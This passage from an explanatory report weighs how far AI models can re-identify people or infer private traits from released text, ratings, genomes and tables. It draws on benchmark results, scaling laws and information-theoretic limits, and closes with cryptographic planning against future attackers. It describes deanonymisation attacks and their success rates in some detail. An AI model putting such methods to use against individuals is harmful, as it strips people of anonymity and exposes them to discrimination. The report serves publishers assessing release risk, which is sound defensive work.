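### Trends across model generations

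The most direct method is to give successive models the same test and extend the line. The slope depends heavily on the test.

| Test | Earlier model | Later model | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight attributes from invented comments | GPT-4: 78% | GPT-5: 80% | over two years |
| Reviewer who wrote an unpublished review | Claude Opus 5.5: 49% | Claude Fable 5.2: 55% | seven weeks |
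| Username behind a recent Reddit comment | Claude Opus 5.5: 17% | Claude Fable 5.2: 31% | seven weeks |
| Whether a person or an AI supplied a text's ideas and its prose | GPT-4o: 27% | Claude Fable 5.2: 91% | about two years |

The first row comes from Du and colleagues' tests with a single prompt, and the others from Desai and colleagues. The last row belongs to the longest series, which covers 72 models released since July 2024, but it measures something other than identifying people. Among the 61 of those models with a score on a general index of AI capability, accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with that score. The researchers tested far fewer models on naming people, so we can't assume that this skill follows the index as closely.

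Two results are too few to establish a trend. A straight line through the two Reddit results reaches 100% at the end of June 2027, and an exponential curve reaches it in February. Neither date is believable, because Fable 5.2 named only 2% of the commenters who had posted nothing else in the same subreddit during the past year. Later models can also be worse: GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon both came out after Opus 5.5 but named fewer of the reviewers (22% and 38%). The trend line should therefore follow the best model available at each date, since an attacker can choose which model to use.

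Saturation can make progress look slower than it is. GPT-4 already got 78% of the attributes right, and some of the remaining comments may not contain enough information for anyone to infer the rest. A publisher who saw only the table's first row might conclude that inference had stopped improving.

Contamination can make progress look faster, because a later model that was trained on the test texts or their answers scores higher without being any better at inference. Desai and colleagues avoided this by using unpublished reviews, and comments posted after Opus 5.5 came out. But a later model has usually been trained on more writing by the same people, which also raises its score. That part of the gain is a real danger to people who keep posting, but it is little evidence of the risk to people who have stopped. The interviews that Wen and Li built from public web pages have a similar problem,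 since some models could name people from memory alone.

Changes in how researchers run or score a test can affect the results as much as a new model. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when Desai and colleagues used it through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but for only 14 when they connected to the model directly. On the ICML reviews, Fable 5.2 scored 55.4% when the researchers accepted abbreviated first names and missing middle names, and 50.1% when they required an exact match. That 5.3-point difference is almost as large as the 6.6-point gap between Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Random variation was much smaller, as five runs of Fable 5.2 on the Reddit comments all scored between 29.9% and 31.1%.

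Confidence ratings are also hard to compare between models. Wen and Li found that Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 44% of the time when it rated a name "high" and 97% of the time when it rated one "very high". For the six strongest configurations, the gap between the two ratings was 7 to 22 points. A trend line for "high-confidence matches" would therefore combine matches that met very different standards of evidence.

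### Spending more effort now

A publisher can also run an attack with more computing power than a real attacker would use today, and treat the result as a preview of what attackers will be able to do when such attacks cost less. This is easy with language models, because many have a setting for how long they reason before answering.

In Lermen and colleagues' test on film discussions, switching GPT-5.2 from low to high effort raised recall from 5.2% to 8.5% at 90% precision, and from 1.4% to 2.8% at 99%. When they matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts, high effort raised recall from 36.0% to 45.1% at 99% precision but made almost no difference at 90% (55.0% with low effort and 54.2% with high), so a publisher who tested only at 90% precision would have missed the gain. In this second test, the extra effort seems to have helped the model reject wrong matches more than find new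 ones.

Desai and colleagues' results allow a rough check of whether effort predicts the next model's performance. They ran several models at different settings on 442 comments from 216 Reddit accounts and grouped the accounts by each model's self-reported familiarity with them.

| Accounts | Opus 5.5, normal effort | Opus 5.5, maximum effort | Fable 5.2, normal effort | Fable 5.2, maximum effort |
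|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 8% |
| A little familiar | 13% | 34% | 18% | 38% |
| Moderately familiar | 65% | 76% | 71% | 85% |
| Very familiar | 78% | 88% | 90% | 89% |
| All with any familiarity | 56% | 69% | 70% | 80% |

On familiar accounts, Opus 5.5 reached 69% at maximum effort in September, and Fable 5.2 reached 70% at normal effort in November. The first result would therefore have been a good forecast of the second, although the comparison is approximate because each model rated its own familiarity and the groups contain different accounts. Attackers can also raise Fable 5.2's effort, which brings its figure to 80%. Someone running the September test would have had almost no warning about unfamiliar accounts, because Opus 5.5 stayed near zero on them at every setting.

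Better tools can serve the same purpose as longer reasoning. In Du and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 working as a team of agents inferred 87% of attributes correctly, more than GPT-5 did with a single prompt. A publisher should therefore try several methods and treat the best result as a minimum for what later attackers will achieve. But extra effort can't supply knowledge that the model lacks, or reveal a signal that only a model trained on other data could detect.

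### Adding information the attacker would get later

Attackers also gain from information that appears after the release, and a publisher can simulate this by giving the tester more information than an attacker could find today. In an experiment with Netflix ratings, Ko and colleagues gave the attacker two, four, six or eight of a subscriber's ratings, with half of them off by one star and the dates off by up to three weeks. The method from the original Netflix study found the right subscriber 56% of the time with two ratings and 90.5% with four. Replacing that method with GPT-5 raised the two-rating figure to 79%. In this experiment, two more ratings therefore helped the attacker more than switching from a 2006 algorithm to a 2025 language model.

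Lermen and colleagues' attack on the film discussions also worked much better on users who had mentioned more films in both places. That doesn't quite show what would happen if a user who had mentioned few films began to mention more, because people who mention many films may also write more distinctively about each one.

*Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) tests whether a chatbot company could tell which user wrote an anonymous conversation by comparing it with conversations it can already attribute. To include later information, the test varies how many attributed conversations the company holds and how recent they are. The attack identified at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of users in a group of about 30, but for at most 10% in groups of 500 to 1,500. In both cases, it wrongly matched no more than 10% of people who weren't in the company's records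 to someone who was.

A publisher of interviews with scientists could do something similar by asking each participant for a draft of their next paper and giving the draft to the tester. This works only for information that the publisher thinks of. Massachusetts could have tested its hospital records against a voter list, but in 1997 it could hardly have tested them against the social media posts of later years.

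### Larger populations

Most tests use a few hundred or a few thousand people, while a real attacker may have to search among millions. The attacker's success rate falls as the number of candidates grows, because more of them resemble the target. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, propose a formula for how fast it falls.

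Suppose an attacker knows a few facts about each person, such as age and ZIP code. People who share the same facts form a group, and the attacker has to guess among them. In a group of four, each guess has a one-in-four chance of being right, so the attacker identifies one of the four members correctly on average. The average is also one for a group of any other size. The expected share of people correctly identified, written κ, is therefore the number of groups divided by the number of people, *n*.

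To predict the number of groups in a larger population, the researchers use a mathematical model called a Pitman-Yor process, which adds people one at a time. If *n* people already form *K* groups, the next person starts a new group with probability (α + *dK*)/(α + *n*) and otherwise joins an existing one, usually a large one. The expected share correctly identified is then:

κ(*n*) = (1/*nd*) × [Γ(1 + α) Γ(*n* + *d* + α) / (Γ(*d* + α) Γ(*n* + α)) − α]

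Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers between the integers. The values of *d* and α follow from two parameters that are easier to interpret:

- **Entropy**, *h*, measures how finely the attacker's facts divide people on average.
- **Tail complexity**, γ, measures how many rare combinations there are. If γ is high, newcomers keep bringing combinations that nobody else has, and κ falls slowly. If γ is low, new combinations run out and κ eventually drops fast.

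A researcher measures κ in several small populations, finds the values of *h* and γ whose curve fits best, and reads off κ for a larger one. In the paper's example, a technique identifies 99% of people in a population of 100 and 80% in a population of 1,000. The law predicts 21% for 10,000, whereas assuming the same 19-point drop for each tenfold increase would give 61%. A simple case shows why the drop is so steep. If there were about 2,100 equally common combinations, the attacker would identify 98% of 100 people and 80% of 1,000. But 10,000 people could form at most 2,100 groups, so the attacker could identify at most 21% of them.

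About 33 bits are enough to single out anyone on Earth only if all combinations of attributes are equally common. With 40 bits of entropy, an attacker would identify 99% of the world's population if γ is 0 but only 45% if γ is 1.

Rocher and colleagues tested the law on 476 curves from census data, phone apps, face recognition and other sources. The table shows the law's typical error (the root mean square) in percentage points.

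| Population compared with the largest one measured | Exact facts, such as demographics | Sets of items, such as apps or purchases | Machine learning, such as matching faces or writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times larger | 5.1 | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| 100 times larger | 12.2 | 10.4 | 18.3 |
| 1,000 times larger | 29.0 | 32.6 | 23.4 |

When forecasting for ten times as many people, the law was clearly more accurate than the other formulas the researchers tried. For a thousand times as many, it was only slightly more accurate than picking a number at random, which had errors of 29 to 35 points. A pilot test with 1,000 people can therefore support a forecast for 10,000, but hardly one for a million.

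Lermen and colleagues used a simpler method for their attack on Hacker News accounts. They measured recall at 90% precision in six candidate pools of 10 to 89,000 accounts and drew a straight line through the results. Each tenfold increase in the pool lowered recall by about 9 points. Recall was 55% at 89,000 candidates, and extending the line gives 45% at one million and 27% at 100 million.

The figure for one million is reasonable, because one million is only 11 times the largest pool measured and the measured points lie close to the line, but 100 million is over a thousand times that pool. For the split Reddit histories, Lermen and colleagues extended a line through just three pool sizes, the largest being 10,000, and got 35% at one million. They call this a coarse estimate with large margins of error. Rocher and colleagues found that extending straight lines in this way can give estimates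 that are far too high or too low. Their own law doesn't apply directly to these results, because it assumes that the attacker names someone for every target, while Lermen and colleagues' attacker could decline.

Both methods forecast how well a fixed technique will work on a larger population, but neither forecasts better techniques. In January 2025, Rocher and colleagues applied their law to a program that recognised authors by their writing and that its developers had tested on 500 people. They predicted that its success would fall quickly beyond 100 to 1,000 people, and concluded that recognising a commenter among all of a country's internet users might work only for a few people with unusual styles or topics. By November 2026, Fable 5.2 could name who wrote 55% of reviews by 3,342 people without a list of candidates. The law may have been right about the older program, which attackers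 no longer need to use.

### Testing today's models on old releases

A backtest runs current models on data from years ago and compares the result with what a careful forecaster would have predicted at the time. A few recent studies come close, although none was designed to grade a forecast.

In Ko and colleagues' Netflix experiment, GPT-5 did barely better than the original method when given eight known ratings. A forecaster in 2008 who assumed that attacks on this file would never improve would have been nearly right about attacks with eight ratings, but would have underestimated the success rate with two ratings by 23 percentage points. These figures come from samples of 1,000 subscribers, so the success rate in the whole file of 480,189 would be lower. GPT-5's training data probably also included accounts of the original attack, which has been famous for most of two decades.

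The AOL searches are a harder case to forecast. Reporters identified one searcher in 2006, so a forecaster could have known that others were identifiable, but would probably have expected each identification to take a skilled person hours or days. Ko and colleagues' agent identified ten people from 40 promising search histories. It used professional directories, institutional websites and archived pages, some of which may not have existed in 2006. The test therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from additional information. Separating the two would require running the new model with only the information available in 2006, and having a person search today's information by hand.

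The 2020 ICML reviews make the cleanest backtest because the conference never published them but has a record of who wrote each one. Earlier studies of anonymous reviewing had relied largely on self-citations to identify writers. Only 7% of the published reviews that Desai and colleagues collected from other fields contain a self-citation. If the ICML reviews were similar, a forecaster counting self-citations in 2020 would have estimated that about 7% of the reviewers could be identified. Six years later, Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55% of the reviews.

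These cases suggest that forecasting "no improvement" works tolerably for tables when the attacker already knows a lot, but badly for prose. Three cases are too few to estimate an error rate, and two of them were already famous failures. The 2020 forecast is also a reconstruction, which makes it easy to build in the mistake one expects to find.

Forecasts with dates and numbers would avoid that problem. Lermen and colleagues predict that future models will let practically every attacker carry out these attacks, and Desai and colleagues expect the risk to grow as models improve. Both are probably right, but nobody could score either prediction. A scorable prediction would be that, by the end of 2028, a model without web access will name the reviewer for at least 75% of the ICML reviews, with the same prompt and scoring. A publisher could ask several specialists for the probability of such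 an event and see how far they disagree. Specialists can still be badly wrong, as El Emam was about how many people are unique in large location files.

### Does the acceleration of 2026 carry over?

AI as a whole may be improving faster than before, in which case forecasts based on older trends would be too low. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of how well its models predict text after their initial training (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The measure, called loss, is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the text that actually comes next. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, calculate that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times faster. If loss is measured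 in natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct text used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

Loss is relevant to privacy because a model predicts text better if it can infer who is writing. But OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on its own code, and a model that improves at predicting that code does not necessarily improve as much at guessing where a commenter lives.

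Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that loss can forecast a model's strength after the initial training on text but doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches the model to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. An agent that searches the web for a name probably depends heavily on reinforcement learning, while recognising an author from memory probably depends more on the initial training, so the two attacks could improve at different speeds.

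Broader measures don't clearly confirm the jump. Two general indexes of capability show no matching break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers. An earlier acceleration, around the time models began to reason before answering, also didn't appear on every measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no sign of it on one of four measures, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

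The jump may also be temporary. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI failed to scale up its initial training for two years and then released the accumulated improvements at once. If so, extending the recent slope would count two years of research as a few months' work. gw doesn't claim to be certain, but the explanation is plausible enough that a publisher shouldn't simply multiply the expected progress by seven. It would be safer to add a scenario in which the models expected in 2030 arrive in 2027.

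### Planning without a date

Mills, the blogger whom Claude couldn't recognise, thinks nobody can tell which AI skills will improve, how fast or when. Mills's example is AI fiction, which went from bad to fairly good in three months in early 2025 and then, in Mills's judgement, hardly improved for almost a year. AI could likewise learn to recognise arbitrary people from their writing in a month or two, or it could take a decade.

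The evidence supports Mills about dates, but many publishers don't need a date. They need to know whether an attack will arrive within the data's secrecy lifetime, the number of years for which an attribute could still harm someone. If a diagnosis could harm a patient for 40 years, it makes little difference whether the attack comes in two years or ten. The exact date matters much more for a company's plans that will be public in 18 months, and in that case the forecast is close to a guess.

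A range of scenarios can also show which assumption matters most. Lermen and colleagues' results on film discussions could serve someone who wants to publish an archive from a similar forum:

| Scenario | Users matched, at 90% precision |
|---|---|
| Low reasoning effort | 5% |
| High reasoning effort | 9% |
| High effort, and the attacker finds five to nine of the same films elsewhere | 23% |
| High effort, and the attacker finds ten or more | 48% |

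For a publisher who would accept a risk of 10%, more effort alone doesn't push the risk above that limit, but more posts elsewhere by the same users do. The publisher should therefore worry less about when the next model arrives and more about whether users will keep discussing the same films under their own names. Removing the most talkative users from the archive might help more than waiting a year to see how models develop.

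Scenarios based on known attacks leave out signals that nobody has discovered, as a patient's sex in a retinal photograph was before 2018.

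## Is there a limit to what any future model could infer?

A future model may find signals that nobody knows about today, but it can't find information that isn't in the data. If nothing in a comment depends on the writer's blood type, no amount of computing will extract it from the comment. This follows from the data-processing inequality in information theory, by which nothing a model computes from the data alone can contain more information about an attribute than the data does.

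Stating the limit in numbers requires a measure of uncertainty. *Entropy* is the average uncertainty about an attribute, in bits. If eight home regions are equally common, the entropy is 3 bits, because it takes three yes-or-no questions, each halving the options, to identify the right one. For a condition that 2% of people have, the entropy is only 0.14 bits, because "no" is nearly always correct. *Mutual information* is how much seeing the data reduces the entropy on average. If reading a comment reduces uncertainty about the writer's region from 3 bits to 2, the comment contains 1 bit of information about the region.

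Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, write the data processing inequality as I(*V*; *V̂*) ≤ I(*V*; *Y*), where *V* is the attribute, *Y* the data and *V̂* the model's guess. It holds if the guess depends on the attribute only through the data. General knowledge, such as where drivers make hook turns, doesn't break this condition, because mutual information already measures what a reader could learn if they knew exactly how texts and attributes are related. Better models come closer to that ideal reader. Knowledge about the particular writer does break the condition, so a limit calculated from the text alone no longer applies.

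### From information to accuracy

Fano's inequality turns an amount of information into a ceiling on accuracy. Suppose a model reads comments that contain 1 bit each, on average, about which of the eight regions the writer lives in. At least 2 of the 3 bits of uncertainty then remain after the model has guessed. Someone who knows the guess could remove the rest in two steps:

1. Ask whether the guess is right. If the model is wrong a share *e* of the time, the answer supplies *H*₂(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*) bits.
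2. If it is wrong, ask which of the other seven regions is correct. This supplies at most log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits, and is necessary only a share *e* of the time.

Together the answers must provide at least 2 bits, so *H*₂(*e*) + 2.81*e* ≥ 2. The smallest error rate that satisfies this is about 37%, where the two terms are 0.95 and 1.05. So no model can be right more than about 63% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

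The ceiling is higher for an attacker who can use a less exact answer. A version of the inequality for approximate answers gives a ceiling of 81% if the attacker may name two regions and 93% if they may name three.

Even the best possible model may fall well short of 63%, depending on how the information is spread across the comments. Each row of this table averages 1 bit per comment.

| What the comments reveal | Accuracy of the best possible model |
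|---|---|
| Every comment rules out four regions and leaves the other four equally likely | 25% |
| A third of the comments name the region, and the rest reveal nothing | 42% |
| Every comment makes one region 63% likely and the other seven equally unlikely | 63% |

The case in the middle row is the most dangerous for individuals, although its average accuracy is lower than the last row's. A third of the writers have lost all protection, and an attacker can tell which ones. A publisher who knew only the 1-bit average or the best model's 42% score would miss this.

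### Why the ceiling is rarely known

Calculating the mutual information requires knowing the true relationship between every possible text and the attribute, which nobody does. Testing a model gives only a lower bound, because the data must contain at least as much information about the attribute as the model's guesses do. For example, GPT-4 correctly guessed the sex of 90% of the Twitter users in the PAN test, half of whom were women. Applying Fano's inequality in reverse shows that their tweets contained somewhere between 0.53 bits of information about sex and the maximum of 1 bit. The specialised program's 82% accuracy gives a lower bound of only 0.32 bits.

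A lower bound can also stay at zero for a long time and then jump. Retinal photographs have always contained as much information about the patient's sex as they do now, but until 2018 nobody had evidence that they contained any.

Very short releases are an exception, because a publisher can count their possible forms. A file with ten yes-or-no answers per person can contain at most 1,024 different records, so an attacker with no other information can correctly single out at most 1,024 of 330 million people on average. This argument doesn't work for ordinary prose, because one sentence has far more possible forms than there are people on Earth. A publisher can also create a limit by adding noise.

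New auxiliary information can raise the limit. If an attacker also has information *X* about the person, the limit becomes I(*V*; *X*, *Y*), which is never lower than I(*V*; *Y*) and can be much higher. In the Australian medical bills, for example, all of a patient's dates had shifted by the same unknown number of days. If every shift from 14 days early to 14 days late were equally likely, the file alone would leave 4.9 bits of uncertainty about the date of an operation. A neighbour who knows the true date of one birth can work out the shift, and from it the exact date of every other treatment. Without the file, the birth date would have been almost no help in finding those dates.

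### Predicting traits from DNA

Genetics is a rare case where researchers can estimate the limit without building a model that reaches it. They compare many unrelated people and check whether pairs who happen to share slightly more DNA are also slightly more alike in, say, height. This lets them estimate the trait's *heritability* from the measured variants, which is the share of the variance (a measure of how much people differ) that those variants together account for, without knowing which variants matter. *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this figure as an upper bound on how well anyone can predict the trait from the DNA.

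Height is the best-studied example. *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data* and *Forensic skeletal and molecular anthropology face to face* give the results of the early studies. The last two rows come from *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues, 2022) and apply to people of European ancestry.

| People studied | DNA variants used | Variance in height explained |
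|---|---|---|
| Over 50,000 | 54 | about 5% |
| Over 180,000 | 180 | about 10% |
| 5.4 million | 12,111 | 40% |
| 5.4 million | over a million | 45% |

Researchers had estimated that common variants could explain 40% to 50% of the variance, so the last two predictions have roughly reached that limit and progress has slowed. When Yengo and colleagues increased the number of Europeans studied from 2.5 million to 4 million, accuracy rose by less than 2.7 percentage points.

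Knowing the limit didn't make it easy to forecast how fast predictions would approach it. An earlier projection was that a study of just over 3 million people would be enough to find 6,000 to 7,000 variants covering more than 90% of the common-variant limit, but it took around 10,000 variants to cover 80% to 90%. The predictions are also much less accurate for people of non-European ancestry, for whom the 12,111 variants explain only 10% to 20% of the variance, mainly because most of the people studied were European. Larger studies of other populations will probably close much of that gap.

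The ceiling rose when researchers measured more of the DNA. Using the whole genomes of 347,630 people, including rare variants, Wainschtein and colleagues estimated it at 71% of the variance in height. If men's heights have a standard deviation of 7 cm, guessing the average for everyone is typically wrong by 7 cm. A prediction that explains 45% of the variance reduces the typical error to 5.2 cm, and one that explains 71% reduces it to 3.8 cm. Someone who published their whole genome years ago has already released the rare variants that future predictions will use.

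Data about relatives can also raise a prediction's accuracy above the limit for common variants. Yengo and colleagues explained about 44% of the variance in height using the parents' average height, and 54% to 55% by adding the child's DNA score.

Population averages can also obscure how much can be inferred about an individual. Hawkes, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals*, found a rare insertion that changes height by about 3.8 cm per copy. Only one person in roughly 3,600 carries it, so it accounts for about 0.01% of the variance in the population, but it shifts a carrier's predicted height by more than half a standard deviation.

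More sensitive traits have lower ceilings, and predictions are much further from reaching them. Wainschtein and colleagues estimate a ceiling of 33% for scores on a reasoning test and 19% for neuroticism. According to *Genetic Predisposition and Infidelity*, common variants could explain at most 12.8% of the variance in people's number of sexual partners, and a DNA score explained about 0.8%. *Large-scale GWAS reveals insights into the genetic architecture of same-sex sexual behavior* (2019) put the ceiling for that trait at 8% to 25% and concluded that the results don't allow meaningful prediction of any individual's behaviour. The five places in the genome that the study linked to the trait together explain far less than 1% of the variance, according to the Broad Institute's *Perspectives on the complex genetics of same-sex sexual behavior*. Larger studies will improve the predictions,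 but even a score that reached 25% would leave three quarters of the variance unexplained.

These ceilings are themselves estimates. *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* warns that the figures for single traits are often still very uncertain and differ between populations. They also leave out interactions between genes. And researchers correct for clues that an attacker could use. Wainschtein and colleagues found that the estimates for education and reasoning were too high unless they allowed for where in the UK people were born. That correction is right for measuring the effect of genes, but someone guessing a person's schooling from DNA could use the geographic clues too.

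Even if no future model could predict much about a person's traits from their genome, the genome could still be used to re-identify them, because matching it to a cousin's doesn't require predicting anything about the donor.

### Rare conditions and false accusations

Even an accurate inference is usually wrong when it says that someone has a rare condition. Suppose 2% of people have a condition, and a model is right about 90% of those who have it and 90% of those who don't. Among 10,000 people, it correctly flags 180 of the 200 with the condition and wrongly flags 980 of the other 9,800. Only 180 of the 1,160 flagged people have the condition, or about 15%. In general:

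Share of positive calls that are right = *p*·*s* / (*p*·*s* + (1 − *p*)·(1 − *t*))

Here *p* is the share of people who have the condition (the base rate), *s* is the share of those people whom the model flags, and *t* is the share of everyone else whom it correctly clears. For 90% of the people it flags to have the condition, *s* and *t* would both have to be about 99.8%.

Schizophrenia affects about 0.7% of people, according to *A review of post-GWAS studies in schizophrenia*. In *Phenome-Wide Associations of Polygenic Scores for Schizophrenia and Major Depression*, a study of Chinese adults, the odds of schizophrenia rose by a factor of 1.67 for each standard deviation increase in the better of two DNA scores. At a base rate of 0.7%, about 2.4% of people in the top 1% of scores would have the illness, so an attacker who predicted schizophrenia for all of them would be wrong more than 97%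 of the time.

The model's false positives protect people only from attackers who mind being wrong. An employer who runs the 90% model on job applicants might estimate that hiring someone with the condition would cost $50,000 and turning away a good applicant $5,000. A flagged applicant has a 15.5% chance of having the condition, so hiring them has an expected cost of about $7,800, and rejecting them about $4,200. The employer saves money by rejecting all 1,160 flagged applicants, including the 980 who don't have the condition. An official looking for dissidents, or a stranger spreading a rumour, may need even less certainty.

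People wrongly flagged may also find it hard to clear themselves, especially if they never learn why someone turned them down. Better models would help these 980 people by exposing the others more accurately. A forecast that counts only correct inferences therefore leaves out much of the harm a weak model can do today.

### Measuring inference against a fair baseline

In the 2% example, a program that answers "no" for everybody is right 98% of the time, which beats the 90% model, but it reveals nothing. Accuracy means little unless we know how well an attacker could have guessed anyway. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (Francis and Wagner, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who infers the sex of construction workers from a released file and is right 98% of the time. If 98% of construction workers are men, the attacker can do equally well by always answering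 "male", even for workers who aren't in the file.

They propose to measure the harm as follows:

1. The tester picks a target and decides what the attacker already knows, such as the target's age and occupation.
2. The tester runs the attack on the anonymised file and records the guess.
3. The tester removes the target from the original data and predicts the same attribute from everyone else's records, using the best statistical method available.
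4. After repeating this for many targets, the tester counts only the attack's improvement over the prediction in step 3 as a loss of privacy.

The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. In 2014 Matthew Fredrikson and colleagues reported that a model for choosing doses of the drug warfarin revealed facts about the patients in its training data. Their attack was 22% more precise than guessing from how common each value was overall. Francis and Wagner point out that it was only 3% more precise for those patients than for patients outside the training data.

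The US Census Bureau had a similar problem when it argued in 2021 that attackers could use its published 2010 tables to infer people's race and ethnicity from their age, sex and census block. Francis showed the next year that guessing the largest group in each block worked better. The bureau then looked only at people who did not belong to that group, and found that an attacker could infer the race and ethnicity of 0.3% of the population, or roughly 900,000 people, with 95% precision.

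An average over everybody would have hidden them, so Francis and Wagner also rank the guesses by confidence and check how precise the most confident ones are. In their experiments on moderately anonymised tables, more than a quarter of the attacks that the previous approach had rated as safe were rated as risky by this revised method.

Their baseline measures whether people are worse off because their own records are in the file, not what an attacker can learn from it about everyone else. For example, removing one patient from a large collection of X-rays labelled with race would hardly change a model trained on it. The measured loss for each patient could therefore be close to zero, even though the release lets attackers infer race from other hospitals' X-rays. A publisher has to assess that harm separately.

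The baseline also changes over time. If attackers can easily find someone's home region elsewhere by 2030, an old comment that reveals it will add little. The relevant quantity is I(*V*; *Y* | *X*), the information that the release adds to whatever the attacker has by then. It can also grow, as it did for the shifted medical dates once the neighbour knew one true date.

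## How does cryptography plan for attackers who do not yet exist?

Encryption turns a message into text that only someone with the right key should be able to read. An attacker can record the encrypted text and keep it until a better method of reading it appears, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". That method may come from a mathematical discovery or from a large quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to solve certain problems much faster than ordinary computers can. Storage is cheap, and ISC2, an association of security professionals, points out that an attacker who has waited for years will hardly mind if the decryption takes another week or two. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose, according to *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin,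 2026).

The classic historical case is Venona, a US project that began in 1943 to read the telegrams of Soviet diplomats and spies. The Soviets used one-time pads. They converted each message into digits and added a random key digit to each, dropping any carried tens, so 8 plus 5 became 3. Nobody can ever read such a message without the key, provided that the key is truly random, as long as the message and never used again. But in 1942 the Soviet makers of the pads printed thousands of pages twice. If two messages *M*₁ and *M*₂ share a key *K*, subtracting one encrypted text from the other removes the key:

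(*M*₁ + *K*) − (*M*₂ + *K*) = *M*₁ − *M*₂

The codebreakers could then work out parts of both messages by guessing common phrases. They read their first important telegrams in 1946. By 1949, telegrams from 1944 had led them to Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed secrets of the American atomic bomb to the Soviet Union. The project ran until 1980 and read at least parts of about 3,000 telegrams. Soviet spies had told Moscow about it by the end of the 1940s, but Moscow could do nothing about the telegrams that the Americans already had.

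### Mosca's inequality

Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that systems meant to keep secrets for a long time need to change their encryption especially early. The rule that carries Michele Mosca's name uses three numbers:

- *x* is the number of years the data must stay secret.
- *y* is the number of years it will take to replace the encryption.
- *z* is the number of years until an attacker can break the current encryption.

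Suppose messages must stay secret for *x* years, replacing the current encryption will take *y* years, and attackers will be able to break it *z* years from now. If *x* + *y* > *z*, attackers could read some messages while they still need to be secret, because the last message under the old encryption goes out *y* years from now and must stay secret for *x* years after that.

Suppose a law firm's emails must stay secret for 8 years, replacing its encryption will take 6, and a large enough quantum computer is 12 years away. Since 8 + 6 = 14, the firm is two years late. An attacker who records its emails during the last two years of the changeover will be able to read them while they are still sensitive. The firm can avoid this by finishing in four years. A hospital whose records must stay secret for 40 years can't solve the problem by moving faster. Even if it replaced all its encryption today,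 an attacker who recorded its traffic yesterday could read it in 12 years, 28 years too early.

Changing encryption takes years because it is built into so many other systems. Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Computing* contrasts this with removing malware or patching software bugs. Some equipment keeps the same encryption for its whole working life, so a machine bought today may have to be replaced when its encryption is no longer safe.

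Estimating *z* is harder than estimating *y*, and an attacker has good reason to hide progress towards breaking the encryption. The University of Waterloo's *What is quantum-safe security?* warns that some advances in quantum computing may not become public until it is too late. The encryption could also be broken in several ways, and *z* is the time until the first of them works. An organisation that considers only quantum computers will overestimate *z* if somebody finds a mathematical shortcut first.

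### Key lengths, margins and replacements

Cryptographers describe the strength of encryption in bits, which here measure the attacker's work rather than information. At *n*-bit security, the best known attack takes about 2^*n* steps, so each extra bit doubles the work. If the computing power available to an attacker doubles every two years, a margin of 16 bits lasts 32 years.

Standards bodies use this kind of calculation to publish key lengths with end dates. In 2001 Arjen Lenstra and Eric Verheul calculated recommended lengths for each year up to 2050. They assumed that a dollar would buy twice as much computing power every 18 months. For systems such as RSA, which depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, they also assumed that better mathematics would halve the attacker's work every 18 months. The second assumption was a guess, but stating it let others check or change it.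 Current US rules also set dates by type of attack. According to Mondaq's *Migrating from traditional algorithms to post quantum cryptography*, federal agencies may use some 112-bit algorithms only during the transition, and after 2035 they may not use even stronger ones that a quantum computer could break.

A longer key is enough protection against some quantum attacks. Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, would reduce the work of reversing the widely used SHA-256 function from 2²⁵⁶ steps to about 2¹²⁸, which is still far out of reach. But Shor's algorithm, published in 1994, finds prime factors so efficiently that no practical key length would protect RSA, so its users need a different algorithm. The US standards agency NIST has published several "post-quantum" standards, which rely on problems that quantum computers are not known to solve efficiently.

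Those problems may turn out to be easier than they look, so cryptographers also plan for having to replace the new algorithms. "Cryptographic agility" means building a system so that its operator can quickly swap one algorithm for another. A system can also combine two algorithms based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both. For the same reason, NIST has chosen a backup called HQC for one of its main standards.

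Keys that expire limit the damage from a stolen key. In many messaging systems, two devices agree on a new key for each conversation and delete it afterwards, so a thief who steals a phone's long-term key next year can't use it to read this year's conversations. Expiry is less useful against someone who records the traffic and later gets a quantum computer. The recording includes the messages the devices used to agree on each key, and the computer could work out the key from those, although it would have to do so separately for each conversation.

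### Secrecy that does not depend on computing power

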